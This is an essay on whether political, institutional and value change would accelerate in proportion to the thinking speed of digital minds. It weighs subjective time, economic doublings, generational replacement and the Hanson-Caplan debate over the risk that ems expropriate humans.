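# Whether political and value change would speed up in proportion to faster digital minds

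## Fast digital minds, subjective time and what counts as political change

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Researchers disagree about whether any existing AI system counts as one, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists have written for decades about societies that would contain many of them, in large part because of how fast such minds could think. Biology fixes how fast neurons fire, whereas a program runs faster on a faster computer. A digital mind might therefore think a thousand times as fast as a human and get through a thousand years of thought in one calendar year. Over the last thousand years, Europe went from feudal lordship to parliamentary democracy, and educated opinion about slavery and heresy reversed. A society of fast minds might go through that much change in a year. Or something other than the speed of thought might set the pace of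 its political and value change, such as how quickly new hardware is built or one generation replaces another.

### Digital minds and subjective time

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes two types of digital mind: uploads, which were once human minds and now run as software, and artificial general intelligences, which engineers build on the principles of computer science and which may have little in common with human psychology. Robin Hanson calls uploads emulations, or "ems". To make an em, someone would scan a particular human brain in fine detail and run a model of it, so the em would start out with that person's memories, habits and political opinions. Findings about human societies from history and social science therefore apply fairly directly to ems, but applying them to other kinds of AI system requires further argument.

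Subjective time is calendar time multiplied by the speed at which a mind runs compared with a human brain. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, use essentially this formula, and add that a computation that runs in half the time produces the same amount of experience. If s is the speed-up factor, the number of subjective years a mind lives through in one calendar year, then:

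subjective time = s × calendar time

At s = 1,000, one calendar day holds 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 subjective years, and an hour holds about six subjective weeks. A term of office lasting four subjective years would end after 35 hours of calendar time. The physical world would seem almost still to such minds. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes an example from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an upload watches through a camera as somebody drops a coffee cup. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, which the upload would experience as more than six minutes. Modest speedups also add up over time. Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year.

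Estimates of how large s could become vary widely. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview about his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson puts the typical em at 1,000 times human speed, with wide variation. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, because computer chips tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. The essay *Why digital minds could be a big deal* describes a hypothetical legal system that has to accommodate minds about 10 million times faster than a brain. At that speed, a calendar day would hold about 27,000 subjective years.

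The larger figures are based on the speed of components, which is a poor guide to the speed of thought, as *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues. A calculation by the research group Epoch AI illustrates the gap. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the hardware has to read the whole model from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of a large open model on a rack of 72 advanced chips, where the reading alone takes nearly a millisecond even at the rack's theoretical top rate. A chip running at a billion cycles per second completes almost 900,000 cycles in that time. So s = 1,000 is best treated as a working assumption. It is Hanson's figure, it is at the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range, and it makes the arithmetic easy. Minds would also run at different speeds, because faster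 running takes more hardware (by Hanson's estimate, roughly twice as much for twice the speed over a wide range) and someone has to pay for it.

Philosophers dispute what subjective duration is and whether it matters in itself. Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that no current account of it explains why a pain would be worse merely because it feels longer. The question of political change requires only a count of how many thoughts, decisions and exchanges a society gets through in a calendar year.

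### Speed, numbers and intelligence

Digital minds could outdo humans by thinking faster, being more numerous or being smarter, and people often confuse these three advantages. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes them as speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with an internet search. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one of them would alone.

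Ten searchers do so little better because some steps in a task have to wait for earlier ones. Computer scientists express this with Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to digital minds. If n processors can share a fraction f of a job, and the rest has to run in sequence, the job finishes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95% of a job can be split among processors, a thousand of them will finish it just under 20 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster. A single worker at s = 1,000 would finish the same job a thousand times faster, if no part of it requires waiting for the outside world. Many political steps have to happen in sequence, so adding members to a parliament does not shorten its debates. A reply has to wait for the speech it answers, and an appeal has to wait for the verdict.

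*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) makes a similar point about research. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell adds that large teams also have to divide up the work and learn from one another's results. He treats gains in the intelligence of each AI system as a separate route to faster progress. This seems right, because a more intelligent mind might immediately see a compromise that a fast but ordinary mind would miss in a century of trying. The value of s can't be used to tell which kind of mind a society has.

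The number of digital minds also matters politically, apart from their speed. Copies of a mind can work and fight, and perhaps vote, so whoever makes the most copies may gain power even if every copy thinks at human speed. This mechanism is different from the one behind the claim that faster minds mean faster history.

Today's AI systems are numerous but not very fast. Their speed relative to humans depends on the measure, but every estimate here is far below 1,000 times. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed, which puts human thought at about 10 words per second. Epoch AI's study of computing supply assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens per second. At the usual rate of about three quarters of an English word per token, that is about 26 words per second, or 2.6 times the speed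 of human thought (s ≈ 2.6). The same model is about 40 times as fast as a person typing 40 words a minute, but it may be slower than a person in conversation. In *Ultra Instinct* (2025), the roboticist Eric Jang put the reaction speed of language models at one or two responses per second, compared with five to ten for people talking to each other.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Epoch AI's report list, *Economic impact of AI*, puts the range for frontier models at 33 to 171 million agents running at once on memory shipped through 2027. Slow data centre construction could delay this, but inference capacity is growing fast. Li's *AI inference capacity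 grew 4.6× in one year* finds that it rose nearly twice as much as raw computing power.

The same hardware can run AI faster or run more of it at once. In Epoch AI's idealised model, a rack becomes more productive as it serves more users at once, up to about 870. Past that point, extra users only slow everyone down. Companies that sell AI by the token therefore have good reason to serve many users at a tolerable speed rather than a few very quickly.

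It is less clear how much large numbers of agents add to capability. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large swarms working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. A population of present-day agents would be huge but only modestly fast, so it is a weak test of what would happen at s = 1,000.

### What can change, and how

"Political change" covers at least four things, and they need not move together.

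- **Who holds power:** the people, parties, firms or groups of minds that actually control the army, the budget and the computers.
- **Formal rules:** constitutions, statutes, treaties and contracts.
- **Informal norms:** expectations that most people keep to although no court enforces them.
- **Basic values:** what people care about for its own sake, such as liberty, equality or the welfare of strangers.

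In nineteenth-century France, the first two changed at very different rates. Between 1804 and 1870 the country had two emperors, three kings and a republic, with revolutions in 1830 and 1848 and a coup in 1851. The Civil Code of 1804, which set out the law of property and contract, stayed in force throughout, so a farmer with good title to his land could still prove in court that it was his after each change of regime. Norms can also change while the formal rules stay the same. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill from Parliament since 1708. Using that power became unthinkable, although no statute removed it.

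Faster thinking could plausibly affect each of the four to a different degree, so an answer that holds for formal rules may fail for values. A legislature of fast minds could draft and debate a law in very little calendar time. It is much less obvious that its members would come to care about different things, since nobody adopts basic values by debating and voting on them.

Political change can also be divided into upheaval and drift. An upheaval is a sudden political break, such as a war, a revolution, a coup or a mass expropriation. Drift is gradual change in norms, values or the working of institutions. France had a series of upheavals with relatively little drift in its property law, while the British royal veto lapsed through drift alone. Bostrom and Shulman warn of wars, revolutions and expropriations that happen on digital timescales and, in a separate proposition, of norms and values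 too fragile to withstand propaganda and a culture shaped by AI systems. Historians can date and count coups, but they can detect drift, if at all, through surveys and slow shifts in how officials apply a law whose wording has stayed the same.

### Why the pace matters to humans

Biological humans would still live in calendar time, however fast the digital minds around them ran. In Hanson's scenario, all humans have to retire because ems do nearly every job more cheaply. As a group, humans are still rich and rapidly getting richer because they own assets in a fast-growing economy, and Hanson advises people to make sure beforehand that they have assets or insurance. But owners rely on other people to honour their claims, and property rights, pensions and legal protection would all depend on institutions made up mostly of fast digital minds.

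At s = 1,000, a human life of 80 years would span 80,000 subjective years for digital minds. Five calendar years would contain as much subjective time as all of recorded history, about 5,000 years. Someone who drew a pension for 20 years would need the promise behind it to hold for 20,000 subjective years, far longer than any human institution has lasted. During eight hours of that person's sleep, the institutions in charge of the pension would have eleven subjective months in which to revise its terms.

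Drift can do as much damage here as upheaval. If a pension's yearly adjustment for inflation is slightly too small, the pension might lose 0.1% of its purchasing power every year. Over 80 years it would lose about 8%, and few pensioners would protest. If it instead lost 0.1% every subjective year, then at s = 1,000 it would lose 63% in the first calendar year.

If political change keeps pace with subjective time, humans would need protections more durable than any society has yet built, and would need them in place before the fast minds arrived. If it keeps pace with something slower, the ordinary safeguards of a stable country might be enough for decades. The answer would also matter to retired ems. Hanson expects ems to have useful careers of about a subjective century, which is some five weeks at their typical speed, and then to retire to slower running. Like humans, these retirees would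 live on their savings under rules that faster minds could rewrite.

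## The claim that a thousandfold speed-up brings a thousandfold change

The simplest view of how often fast minds would rewrite such rules is that politics speeds up exactly as much as thought does. On this view, the proportional claim, a society of minds running s times faster than humans changes politically and morally s times as fast per calendar year. For upheavals, the claim is a multiplication:

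upheavals per calendar year = s × upheavals per year in a comparable human society

Under this claim, a thousandfold speed-up would take a country from one revolution a century to ten a year. The two main sources for the claim both use it within a larger conditional argument.

### Bostrom and Shulman's conditional

Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept happening at historically typical intervals, but on digital timescales, a normal human lifespan would contain an implausibly large number of them. They conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

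They don't say what a typical interval is, but the conclusion depends very little on it. At s = 1,000, an 80-year human life would contain 800 upheavals if one came every 100 subjective years, and 80 if one came every 1,000. For a person to have a 90% chance of living through 80 calendar years without any, upheavals would have to come only about once every 760,000 subjective years, more than twice as long as our species has existed.

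Bostrom and Shulman argue only about what would follow if the proportional claim were true. They do not argue that upheavals would keep their historical spacing in subjective time, and they put forward all their propositions tentatively. Their conditional could be true even if the proportional claim is false.

### Hanson's retirees and Caplan's objection

The other source is a dispute about whether humans could live safely on their savings among ems. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, suggests that humans might become like today's retirees, whom workers rarely kill or rob. He says workers leave retirees alone because robbing them would threaten the legal, financial and political order that everyone else relies on, and because workers have many personal ties to them. Hanson thinks ems might spare humans for the same reasons, provided that ems and humans use the same or closely connected institutions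 and keep many direct ties. Ems would not expect to become human in the way that workers expect to grow old, but they would expect to retire, and retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways.

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, attacked this hope in a review on the economics site Econlib (2016). He pointed out that ems live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year is around 40%. The first humans to live alongside ems would live to see the end of human dominance.

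Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give. He said that "a reasonable hope" is far from "don't worry", and that his book had made clear he could say little about what would follow the em era, which might last only a year or two. Caplan answered, also on Econlib, that nobody had asked for guarantees. He said his own argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out one year into the em era, and he asked whether that argument was wrong and, if so, why.

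Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic in his reply, and had little reason to, because he makes a similar point in his book. He warns there that the instability of em civilization limits how long slow em retirees, like humans, can expect to live. But Caplan claims more in his rejoinder than his arithmetic supports. The 40% chance is less than even, and it was a chance of expropriation, which people can survive.

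Caplan doesn't believe the conclusion himself. He thinks employers would copy the most docile and hard-working people they could find, so real ems would pose no serious threat even in the long run. He is criticizing Hanson's picture of ems as psychologically ordinary people. In a shorter assessment on Econlib, he argues that humans stay in charge of business and politics if digital minds are robot-like, but that if they are human-like, a small risk per em generation becomes a very high risk per human generation.

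### How many generations fit into a year

Caplan's 40% comes from a standard formula. If each generation has a chance p of expropriating humans, the chance that at least one of n generations does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that every generation leaves humans alone is the chance that one generation does, raised to the power of the number of generations. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one generation does not. With p = 0.5%, that chance is 39% over a hundred generations.

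If a generation lasts 25 years, a hundred generations take 2,500 subjective years, so ems would have to run at 2,500 times human speed to fit them into one calendar year. Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, which allows 40 generations a year. With 40 generations, the risk is 18%.

It is also unclear what counts as a generation for ems. Twenty-five years is roughly the age gap between human parents and their children, but in Hanson's scenario em children are rare and nearly all new ems start as copies of adults. The nearest equivalent may be a career, which lasts about a subjective century, and only ten would fit into a calendar year. The table keeps Caplan's 0.5% and the working speed of s = 1,000, and varies only the length of a generation.

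| Subjective years per generation | Generations per calendar year | Risk within 1 year | Risk within 2 years | Risk within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 25 | 40 | 18% | 33% | 87% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 10% | 39% |

If generations are longer, the first year is much safer than Caplan's figure implies, and humans might get through a two-year em era. But a human retirement still wouldn't be safe, because the risk passes 50% in the fourth calendar year with 25-year generations and in the fourteenth with century-long ones.

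The 0.5% figure is only an illustration. At 25 years per generation, it amounts to one expropriation every 5,000 years, or about one in all of recorded history. Caplan meant the number to be generous to Hanson, and by the human record it is, since revolutionary governments in Russia, China and Cuba seized most of the large property in their countries in the twentieth century alone.

### The premises behind the sum

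The formula turns a small risk into a large one only if four things are true:

- Risk attaches to subjective time, so that a thousand years of em thought carry as much of it as a thousand years of human history.
- The risk is the same in every generation.
- Generations are independent, so that the restraint of one is no evidence about the next.
- Risk accumulates, because one failure is enough and nothing that happens later undoes it.

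The rest of the argument depends on the premise about subjective time, which puts 40 generations into a year. Neither Caplan nor Bostrom and Shulman argue for it. The premise would fail if upheavals mostly followed events tied to the calendar. If a society's revolutions came after bad harvests, for example, faster thinking would not make them more frequent, because there would still be one harvest a year.

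Caplan rejects the premise of constant risk. In his shorter assessment, he expects the risk to rise because within a few of their own generations ems would have a separate identity and separate social networks. They would also vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth while contributing nothing to the economy. This is a serious objection to Hanson's view, since his hope depends partly on personal ties between ems and humans. If the risk starts at 0.5% and grows by 2% of its own size each generation, the chance of expropriation in the first 40 generations is 26% instead of 18%.

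There are also reasons to expect the risk to fall. Hanson expects the human share of total wealth to shrink even as humans get richer, so there would be less and less to gain from robbing them. Every generation of ems would need protection for its own retirement, although ems could write a law that protected retired ems but not humans. Property rules may also become safer with age as courts, lenders and firms come to depend on them. If the risk started at 0.5% and fell to one-half of that level in the second generation, one-third in the third and so on, the total risk over 80 calendar years, or 3,200 generations, would be about 4%. With a constant risk of 0.5% per generation, the chance that humans kept their property for that long would be about one in ten million.

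Nobody knows which of these patterns would hold, but the answer matters far more than whether a generation lasts 25 years or 100. Hanson recommends integrating em and human institutions, which makes sense as an attempt to keep the risk from rising.

The independence premise looks like a technicality, but dropping it changes the long-run answer completely. Caplan's 0.5% could describe a world in which every em society runs a 0.5% risk in each generation. It could equally describe our ignorance about which kind of society we will get. Suppose half of all possible em societies have institutions or values that carry a 1% risk per generation, while in the other half the risk is zero. The average risk in the first generation is still 0.5%. But the chance of expropriation within n generations is now

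½ × (1 − 0.99^n)

After 100 generations this gives 32%, not far below the 39% of the simple sum. After 1,000 generations, or 25 calendar years at 40 generations a year, it gives 50%, while the simple sum gives 99%. By then nearly all the risky societies have failed, and the safe ones remain safe no matter how many generations pass.

In this example, past restraint is evidence of future restraint. Someone who sees that an em society has left humans alone for 100 generations should raise the probability that it is safe from 50% to 73%, and lower the estimated risk from the next generation from 0.5% to 0.27%. Even if the safe half carries a risk of 0.01% per generation, the overall chance of expropriation within 80 calendar years is 64%, which is high but far from certain.

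Real societies probably fall between the two calculations. Each generation inherits constitutions, habits and enemies from the last, so the risks they face can hardly be independent. But a society that is safe under one set of conditions may not stay safe when they change, and much could change in 1,000 generations. If the kind of society matters this much, humans would do better to worry about how the first em institutions are set up than about the exact value of s.

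The premise that risk accumulates is sound for extermination but doubtful for much else. Many upheavals leave ordinary owners alone, as France's did in the nineteenth century. Later governments also sometimes return what earlier ones took, as several eastern European countries did after 1989. If an em regime seized human property and its successors returned it 25 subjective years later, the owners would have been without it for nine calendar days, which most people with some food in the house could get through. Frequent upheaval matters less to humans if recovery is equally fast, although anyone who died or lost a home in those nine days would not benefit from it.

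### Trends, random walks and returns to a baseline

How far a norm drifts depends on the size and direction of each year's change and on how that change relates to earlier ones. For example, the share of income that a society thinks it owes to people who do no work might rise or fall a little every subjective year.

If it moves by the same amount in the same direction every year, it follows a trend:

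distance after n years = m × n

Here m is how far the norm moves each year. Over a thousand times as many years, the norm moves a thousand times as far, which matches the proportional claim.

If each step is as likely to go up as down, whatever happened before, the norm follows a random walk. Many of the steps cancel out, and the typical distance from the starting point (its standard deviation) grows only with the square root of time:

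typical distance after n years = σ × √n

If a norm drifts randomly, with a typical yearly step of size σ, the distance it typically moves grows with the square root of the number of years. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, so a thousand times as many years take the norm only about 32 times as far.

A norm may also have a baseline that something keeps pulling it back to. The baseline might be a feature of human psychology or a constitutional court that corrects departures from an old text. Then

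typical distance after n years = σ × √((1 − φ^(2n)) / (1 − φ²))

where φ is the fraction of any departure that survives to the next year. Since φ is less than 1, the term φ^(2n) shrinks towards zero as the years go by, and the distance stops growing. If 90% of a departure survives each year, the typical distance is 1 step after one year, 2.15 steps after ten and 2.29 after a thousand. A thousandfold speed-up would bring this norm to its limit sooner and then make no further difference. Which human attitudes behave like this is a question for survey research.

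The pension that shrank by 0.1% every subjective year, and so by 63% in the first calendar year, had errors that all went in the same direction. If minds of the same speed made yearly errors of the same size, but as likely to favour the pensioner as to hurt her, the pension would typically be off by about 3% after that year. If an independent office also corrected a tenth of any accumulated error every subjective year, it would typically be off by about 0.2%. After 80 calendar years, the first pension would be worth practically nothing, the second would typically be off by something like 28%, and the third would still be off by about 0.2%.

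A defender of the proportional claim can reply that even a weak trend eventually outweighs chance. Suppose a norm follows a random walk with a yearly trend one hundredth the size of a typical random step. After 5,000 years, the trend would have moved the norm by 50 steps and chance by about 71, so a historian with records of the whole period could not be sure there was a trend. After 80,000 subjective years, one human lifetime at s = 1,000, the trend would have moved it by 800 steps and chance by about 283. This is a good reply, because human history is too short to rule out slow trends that would dominate the lives of people living alongside fast minds. But it applies only to norms that can move without limit, and many cannot. A tax rate, for example, cannot stay above 100% for long.

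### Measured rates of cultural change

Some evidence about which of these patterns culture follows comes from archaeology. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 rates of change in human technologies with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. The technologies include arrowheads and other projectile points, pots, clay pipes and houses, and each rate describes change in a single dimension, such as the length of a point or the thickness of a pot's wall. The rates are expressed in darwins, a unit from biology. A rate in darwins is the difference between the natural logarithms of the earlier and later measurements, divided by the time between them in millions of years.

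Perreault found that the measured rate of technological change depends heavily on the interval over which it is measured. A typical technological trait changes by 2.2% over one year but by only 42% over 1,000 years. If the yearly rate continued in one direction, a three-centimetre arrowhead would be more than 100,000 kilometres long after a millennium.

In his statistical model, the rate of change is proportional to the interval raised to the power of about −0.6. Total change is rate multiplied by time, so it is proportional to the interval raised to the power of about 0.4. A thousand times as much time therefore brings about 16 times as much change, measured in logarithms. A steady trend would bring 1,000 times as much and a random walk about 32 times, so the typical artefact changed less than it would have in a random walk.

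He gives two reasons why this might happen, both of which biologists had already proposed for animals. Over a long interval, a trait is likely to have gone up and down several times, and these reversals cancel out in the average. Traits can also change only so much, because an arrowhead has to fly and a pot has to hold together, but the interval that the change is divided by can grow without limit. Some traditions hardly change, such as Japanese swordmaking, which followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

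The figure of 16 is rough. Two small samples of pots will differ slightly by chance even if potters have changed nothing, and this error inflates rates over short intervals more than rates over long ones, which would make long-run change look relatively smaller than it is. Perreault points out that archaeologists can only measure a change if they can recognise the later object as a descendant of the earlier one, so his sample probably leaves out some of the fastest changes. The rates also range from 7 darwins to more than 600,000.

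A bigger problem for the question of political change is that Perreault measured objects. He says it is unclear how far his findings extend to social norms, institutions or political structures. Wood and clay constrain the people who work them in ways that have no obvious counterpart for legislators. Wand and colleagues (2024) used data closer to politics in *Is there a typical rate of cultural evolution?* They estimated rates for 23 regions of the world from Seshat, a databank of world history that records nine characteristics of social complexity. But complexity is different from who holds power or what people value, since a kingdom and a republic can be equally complex.

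Even if Perreault's pattern held for norms, a fast society could still change quickly. If years of thought set the pace, one calendar year at s = 1,000 would bring as much change as a thousand years of human history, so the comparison with Europe's path from feudal lordship to parliamentary democracy could still be right. But multiplying the change people saw last year by 1,000 would overstate the total, because the reversals and limits that hold down change over a thousand years would all operate within that one year.

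Over a human lifetime, the patterns differ less than one might expect. At a thousandfold speed-up, 80 years becomes 80,000 subjective years, which is 16 times as long as recorded history. Over that period, a norm following a trend would move 16 times as far as it has in recorded history. A norm following a random walk would move four times as far, and one following Perreault's pattern about three times as far. Even three times the change from Bronze Age kingship to modern democracy would be hard for a pension scheme to survive.

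The effect Perreault found can also make history seem to accelerate more than it has. Archaeologists can usually date recent objects more closely than ancient ones, so they measure recent change over shorter intervals, which give higher rates. This explains part of the apparent speed-up of material culture towards the present. Anyone who projects a recent burst of political change onto a faster society risks the same mistake.

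Choosing the unit of time is a further difficulty. Perreault concluded that technologies change faster than animals do, by about 50% over a one-year interval. According to Scientific American, this seemed to contradict a later study by the biologist Armand Leroi's team. Perreault's answer, as reported by Inside Science, was that the animals in that study had generations of only about a year, and that the right comparison is with a species whose generations are as long as ours. If a moth and a style of pottery change equally fast per year, the pottery changes far more per generation, because about twenty generations of moths pass for every generation of potters. Digital minds add a third unit, the year of thought. Human records cannot separate it from calendar years or generations, because a human year of thought has always taken one calendar year and human generations have always lasted a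 few decades.

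## What else could set the pace: generations, economic doublings and outside events

Biologists and financial economists have faced the same difficulty in choosing a unit of time. They have made more progress because the ratio between the possible units varies in their data. A mouse generation lasts a few months and a human generation a few decades, and trading on every stock exchange is busier in some hours than in others.

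Mutations can accumulate with years or with generations, and a single genome can contain both kinds. If most mutations are errors that cells make when they copy DNA for sperm and eggs, species that breed early should accumulate more of them per year. Rodent DNA has indeed changed faster per year than primate DNA. But Kong and colleagues, who compared the genomes of Icelandic parents and children in 2012, found about two extra new mutations for every extra year of the father's age. Some kinds of mutation come mostly from chemical decay rather than copying, and these accumulate at a fairly steady yearly rate across primates.

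Financial prices swing sharply in some periods and barely move in others. To explain this, Peter Clark suggested in 1973, using data on cotton futures, that prices follow an ordinary random walk that advances with trading activity rather than clock time. Ané and Geman reported in 2000 that the number of trades was a better measure of time than the volume traded, and that share returns followed a bell curve when time was measured this way. In 2006 Gillemot, Farmer and Lillo tested the idea on records of individual trades in New York and London. When they counted time in trades, prices still had calm and volatile periods, so trading activity explained only a small part of the pattern.

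Politics offers no such data, so the choice of clock there has to rest on how particular changes come about.

### Six candidate pacemakers

A society's pacemaker is the process whose speed best predicts how fast the society changes. At least six processes are candidates, and each explains some political changes well and others badly.

Calendar years explain the timing of changes that someone has tied to a date. For example, Britain handed Hong Kong to China in 1997 because its 99-year lease on most of the colony's land, signed in 1898, was expiring. But calendar years are a poor guide to the end of communist rule in eastern Europe, which had lasted four decades and then collapsed across six countries in about six months.

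Subjective years measure how much thinking a society has done, so they should explain changes that people reach mainly by argument. In 1787, delegates in Philadelphia wrote the US Constitution behind closed doors in under four months. At s = 1,000, the same debates would take less than three hours. But subjective years do not explain why English labourers' wages rose after 1349. Plague had killed a large part of the population, so the survivors could ask for higher pay.

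Some changes happen as one generation replaces another. Many immigrant families in the United States speak their original language in the first generation, both that language and English in the second, and only English in the third. Generational replacement can't explain why American opposition to entering the Second World War all but vanished within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor, because the population was the same before and after.

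Economic doublings measure how much more a society can produce. Hanson thinks new attitudes come less from moral progress than from people adapting to new situations, which is a reason to expect values to change as economies double. South Korea's economy grew much faster than Britain's had, and its workforce left farming in about forty years, compared with well over two hundred in Britain. Doublings are worse at explaining who holds power. China's output doubled at least five times between 1978 and 2018, and the Communist Party governed throughout.

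Exchanges between minds are the messages, bargains and quarrels through which people learn what others think and will do. They explain why the Leipzig marches of autumn 1989 grew from thousands of people to hundreds of thousands within weeks, since each march showed onlookers how many others shared their opinion. But they don't explain changes in formal rules well. Americans exchange far more messages than they did in 1971, yet they have since added only one amendment to their constitution, which Congress had proposed in 1789.

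Outside events, such as droughts, epidemics and invasions, don't arise from a society's own thinking. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* argues that climate change was the main driver of the social transformations between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago, when foragers settled down and later took up farming. But it also argues that once people had domesticated plants and animals, innovation depended less and less on the natural environment and no longer needed climate shocks to drive it.

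### One society on every clock

Suppose a society of digital minds runs at s = 1,000, its economy doubles every month, and its members have working lives of 100 subjective years. The table compares one calendar year in that society with one calendar year among humans today, who work for about 40 years and whose economy doubles about every 15 years.

| Candidate pacemaker | One calendar year among humans | One calendar year in the fast society | Speed-up |
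|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subjective years | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Generations (working lives) | 1/40 | 10 | 400 |
| Economic doublings | 1/15 | 12 | 180 |
| Exchanges between two minds | the human rate | up to 1,000 times the human rate | 1 to 1,000 |
| Outside events | one year of weather, harvests and orbits | one year of weather, harvests and orbits | 1 |

The second row of the table shows the proportional claim. If generations set the pace, change speeds up only 400-fold, because these minds work for longer than people do before they grow inflexible and retire. If economic doublings set it, one calendar year brings as much change as about 180 years at today's rate of growth. If outside events set it, change doesn't speed up at all, and the fast society would do a thousand years of thinking between one harvest and the next.

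The speed of an exchange depends on who is talking to whom. Two fast minds can hold a natural conversation in virtual reality only if signals travel between them in less than their reaction time. Hanson puts the maximum distance at 15 kilometres for minds at s = 1,000. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, so such a mind would wait over two subjective minutes for a reply from there, which is tolerable for letters but not for debate. If a human took an hour to answer its question, it would wait six subjective weeks.

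The total number of exchanges also depends on how many minds there are. In the blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson suggests that half of em economic growth could come from making more ems. The population would then double six times a year, growing 64-fold. It is unclear how much this would speed up politics, since a larger population also has more people to persuade.

### Why fast minds might find their world slow

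The economy in this example grows 180 times as fast as ours, while its members think 1,000 times as fast as we do. It therefore doubles every month, which is about 83 subjective years for them, compared with 15 years for us. To them, their economy would seem to change less than a fifth as quickly as ours does to us.

Hanson (2017), in *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, makes this point with rounder numbers. In the talk he says that the em world grows only about a hundred times faster than ours, so ems at their typical speed see the world around them change more slowly than we do. Put generally:

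subjective doubling time = s × calendar doubling time

The economy now grows a little over sixfold during a 40-year human career, but it would grow about 2.3-fold during an em career of 100 subjective years. Ems would still experience much faster growth than people did in the farming era, when Hanson estimates that output took about 900 years to double.

Minds in the same city would experience economic growth at very different rates. A mind at s = 180 would see the economy double every 15 subjective years, as we do. Slower minds would find the world hectic, and Hanson expects ems below the typical speed to see their jobs change before their careers end. Humans, at s = 1, would see the economy double every month.

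The result depends partly on Hanson's assumptions about work. In *Researcher Returns Diminish* he argues that ems would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a subjective century or more into one economic doubling, so that what they learned when young would stay useful. With monthly doublings, that requires a speedup of s = 1,200 or more. On this account, the world would seem slow to ems because employers would choose speeds that made it seem slow. Employers would have less reason to choose such speeds for a digital mind that could retrain easily.

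Hanson's writing points both ways on whether politics would also seem slow to the inhabitants. In the same post he counts ten economic doublings as at least ten subjective centuries, which he says is ample time for a whole age of cultural and social change. This implies that culture changes at a pace set by subjective time. But in his book he writes that attitudes change mostly because people adapt to new situations. If so, culture should follow the economy, and ten doublings would bring about as much cultural change as we get in 150 years. I expect both mechanisms to operate, with fashions and arguments following subjective time and attitudes to work, family and wealth following the economy.

 

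### Where the monthly doubling comes from

Hanson's first reason for the monthly figure is a pattern in economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years and found three eras of steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers. In his preferred model, industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, but the actual figure is about 15 because the transition is incomplete. If the next era speeds growth up by as much as earlier ones did, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

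The answer depends on the model. A simpler model in the same paper, which adds four growth curves, fits the data almost as well and gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. At s = 1,000, those would be 50, 100, 1,000 or 4,000 subjective years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson writes that a speed-up of 60 to 250 times would cut the present 15-year doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months. His range is closer to what the 6.3-year figure would give.

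His second reason is how fast factories can copy themselves. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* observes that factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that extra machines are of little use without extra workers, who take decades to raise. If factories could also make the workers, a shortage of workers would no longer hold back growth, and the economy could double every month or so. Hanson lists as a myth the idea that fast ems would greatly increase growth. The doubling time hardly depends on how fast the workers think, so a pace set by economic doublings can differ greatly from one set by subjective years.

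Both grounds are speculative. Hanson claims only that the historical pattern "weakly suggests" a faster era, and three eras are a very small sample. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds most premodern growth data extremely unreliable. One widely used set of population estimates, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, seems to go back to a single speculative paragraph, and Hanson's series draws on the same tradition of estimates. In the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, David Roodman, who has modelled the same history, objected that Hanson's paper has no explicit statistical model. He added that the same reasoning could be repeated to predict a further revolution within days, with a doubling time of seconds.

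The factory argument doesn't depend on ancient population figures, but estimates of how quickly factories could copy themselves differ. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that a modern machine shop or industrial park could reproduce itself in months to a year. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates that an economy with free robot labour and present production methods could double in about seven months at best, though better technology might shorten this to weeks. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

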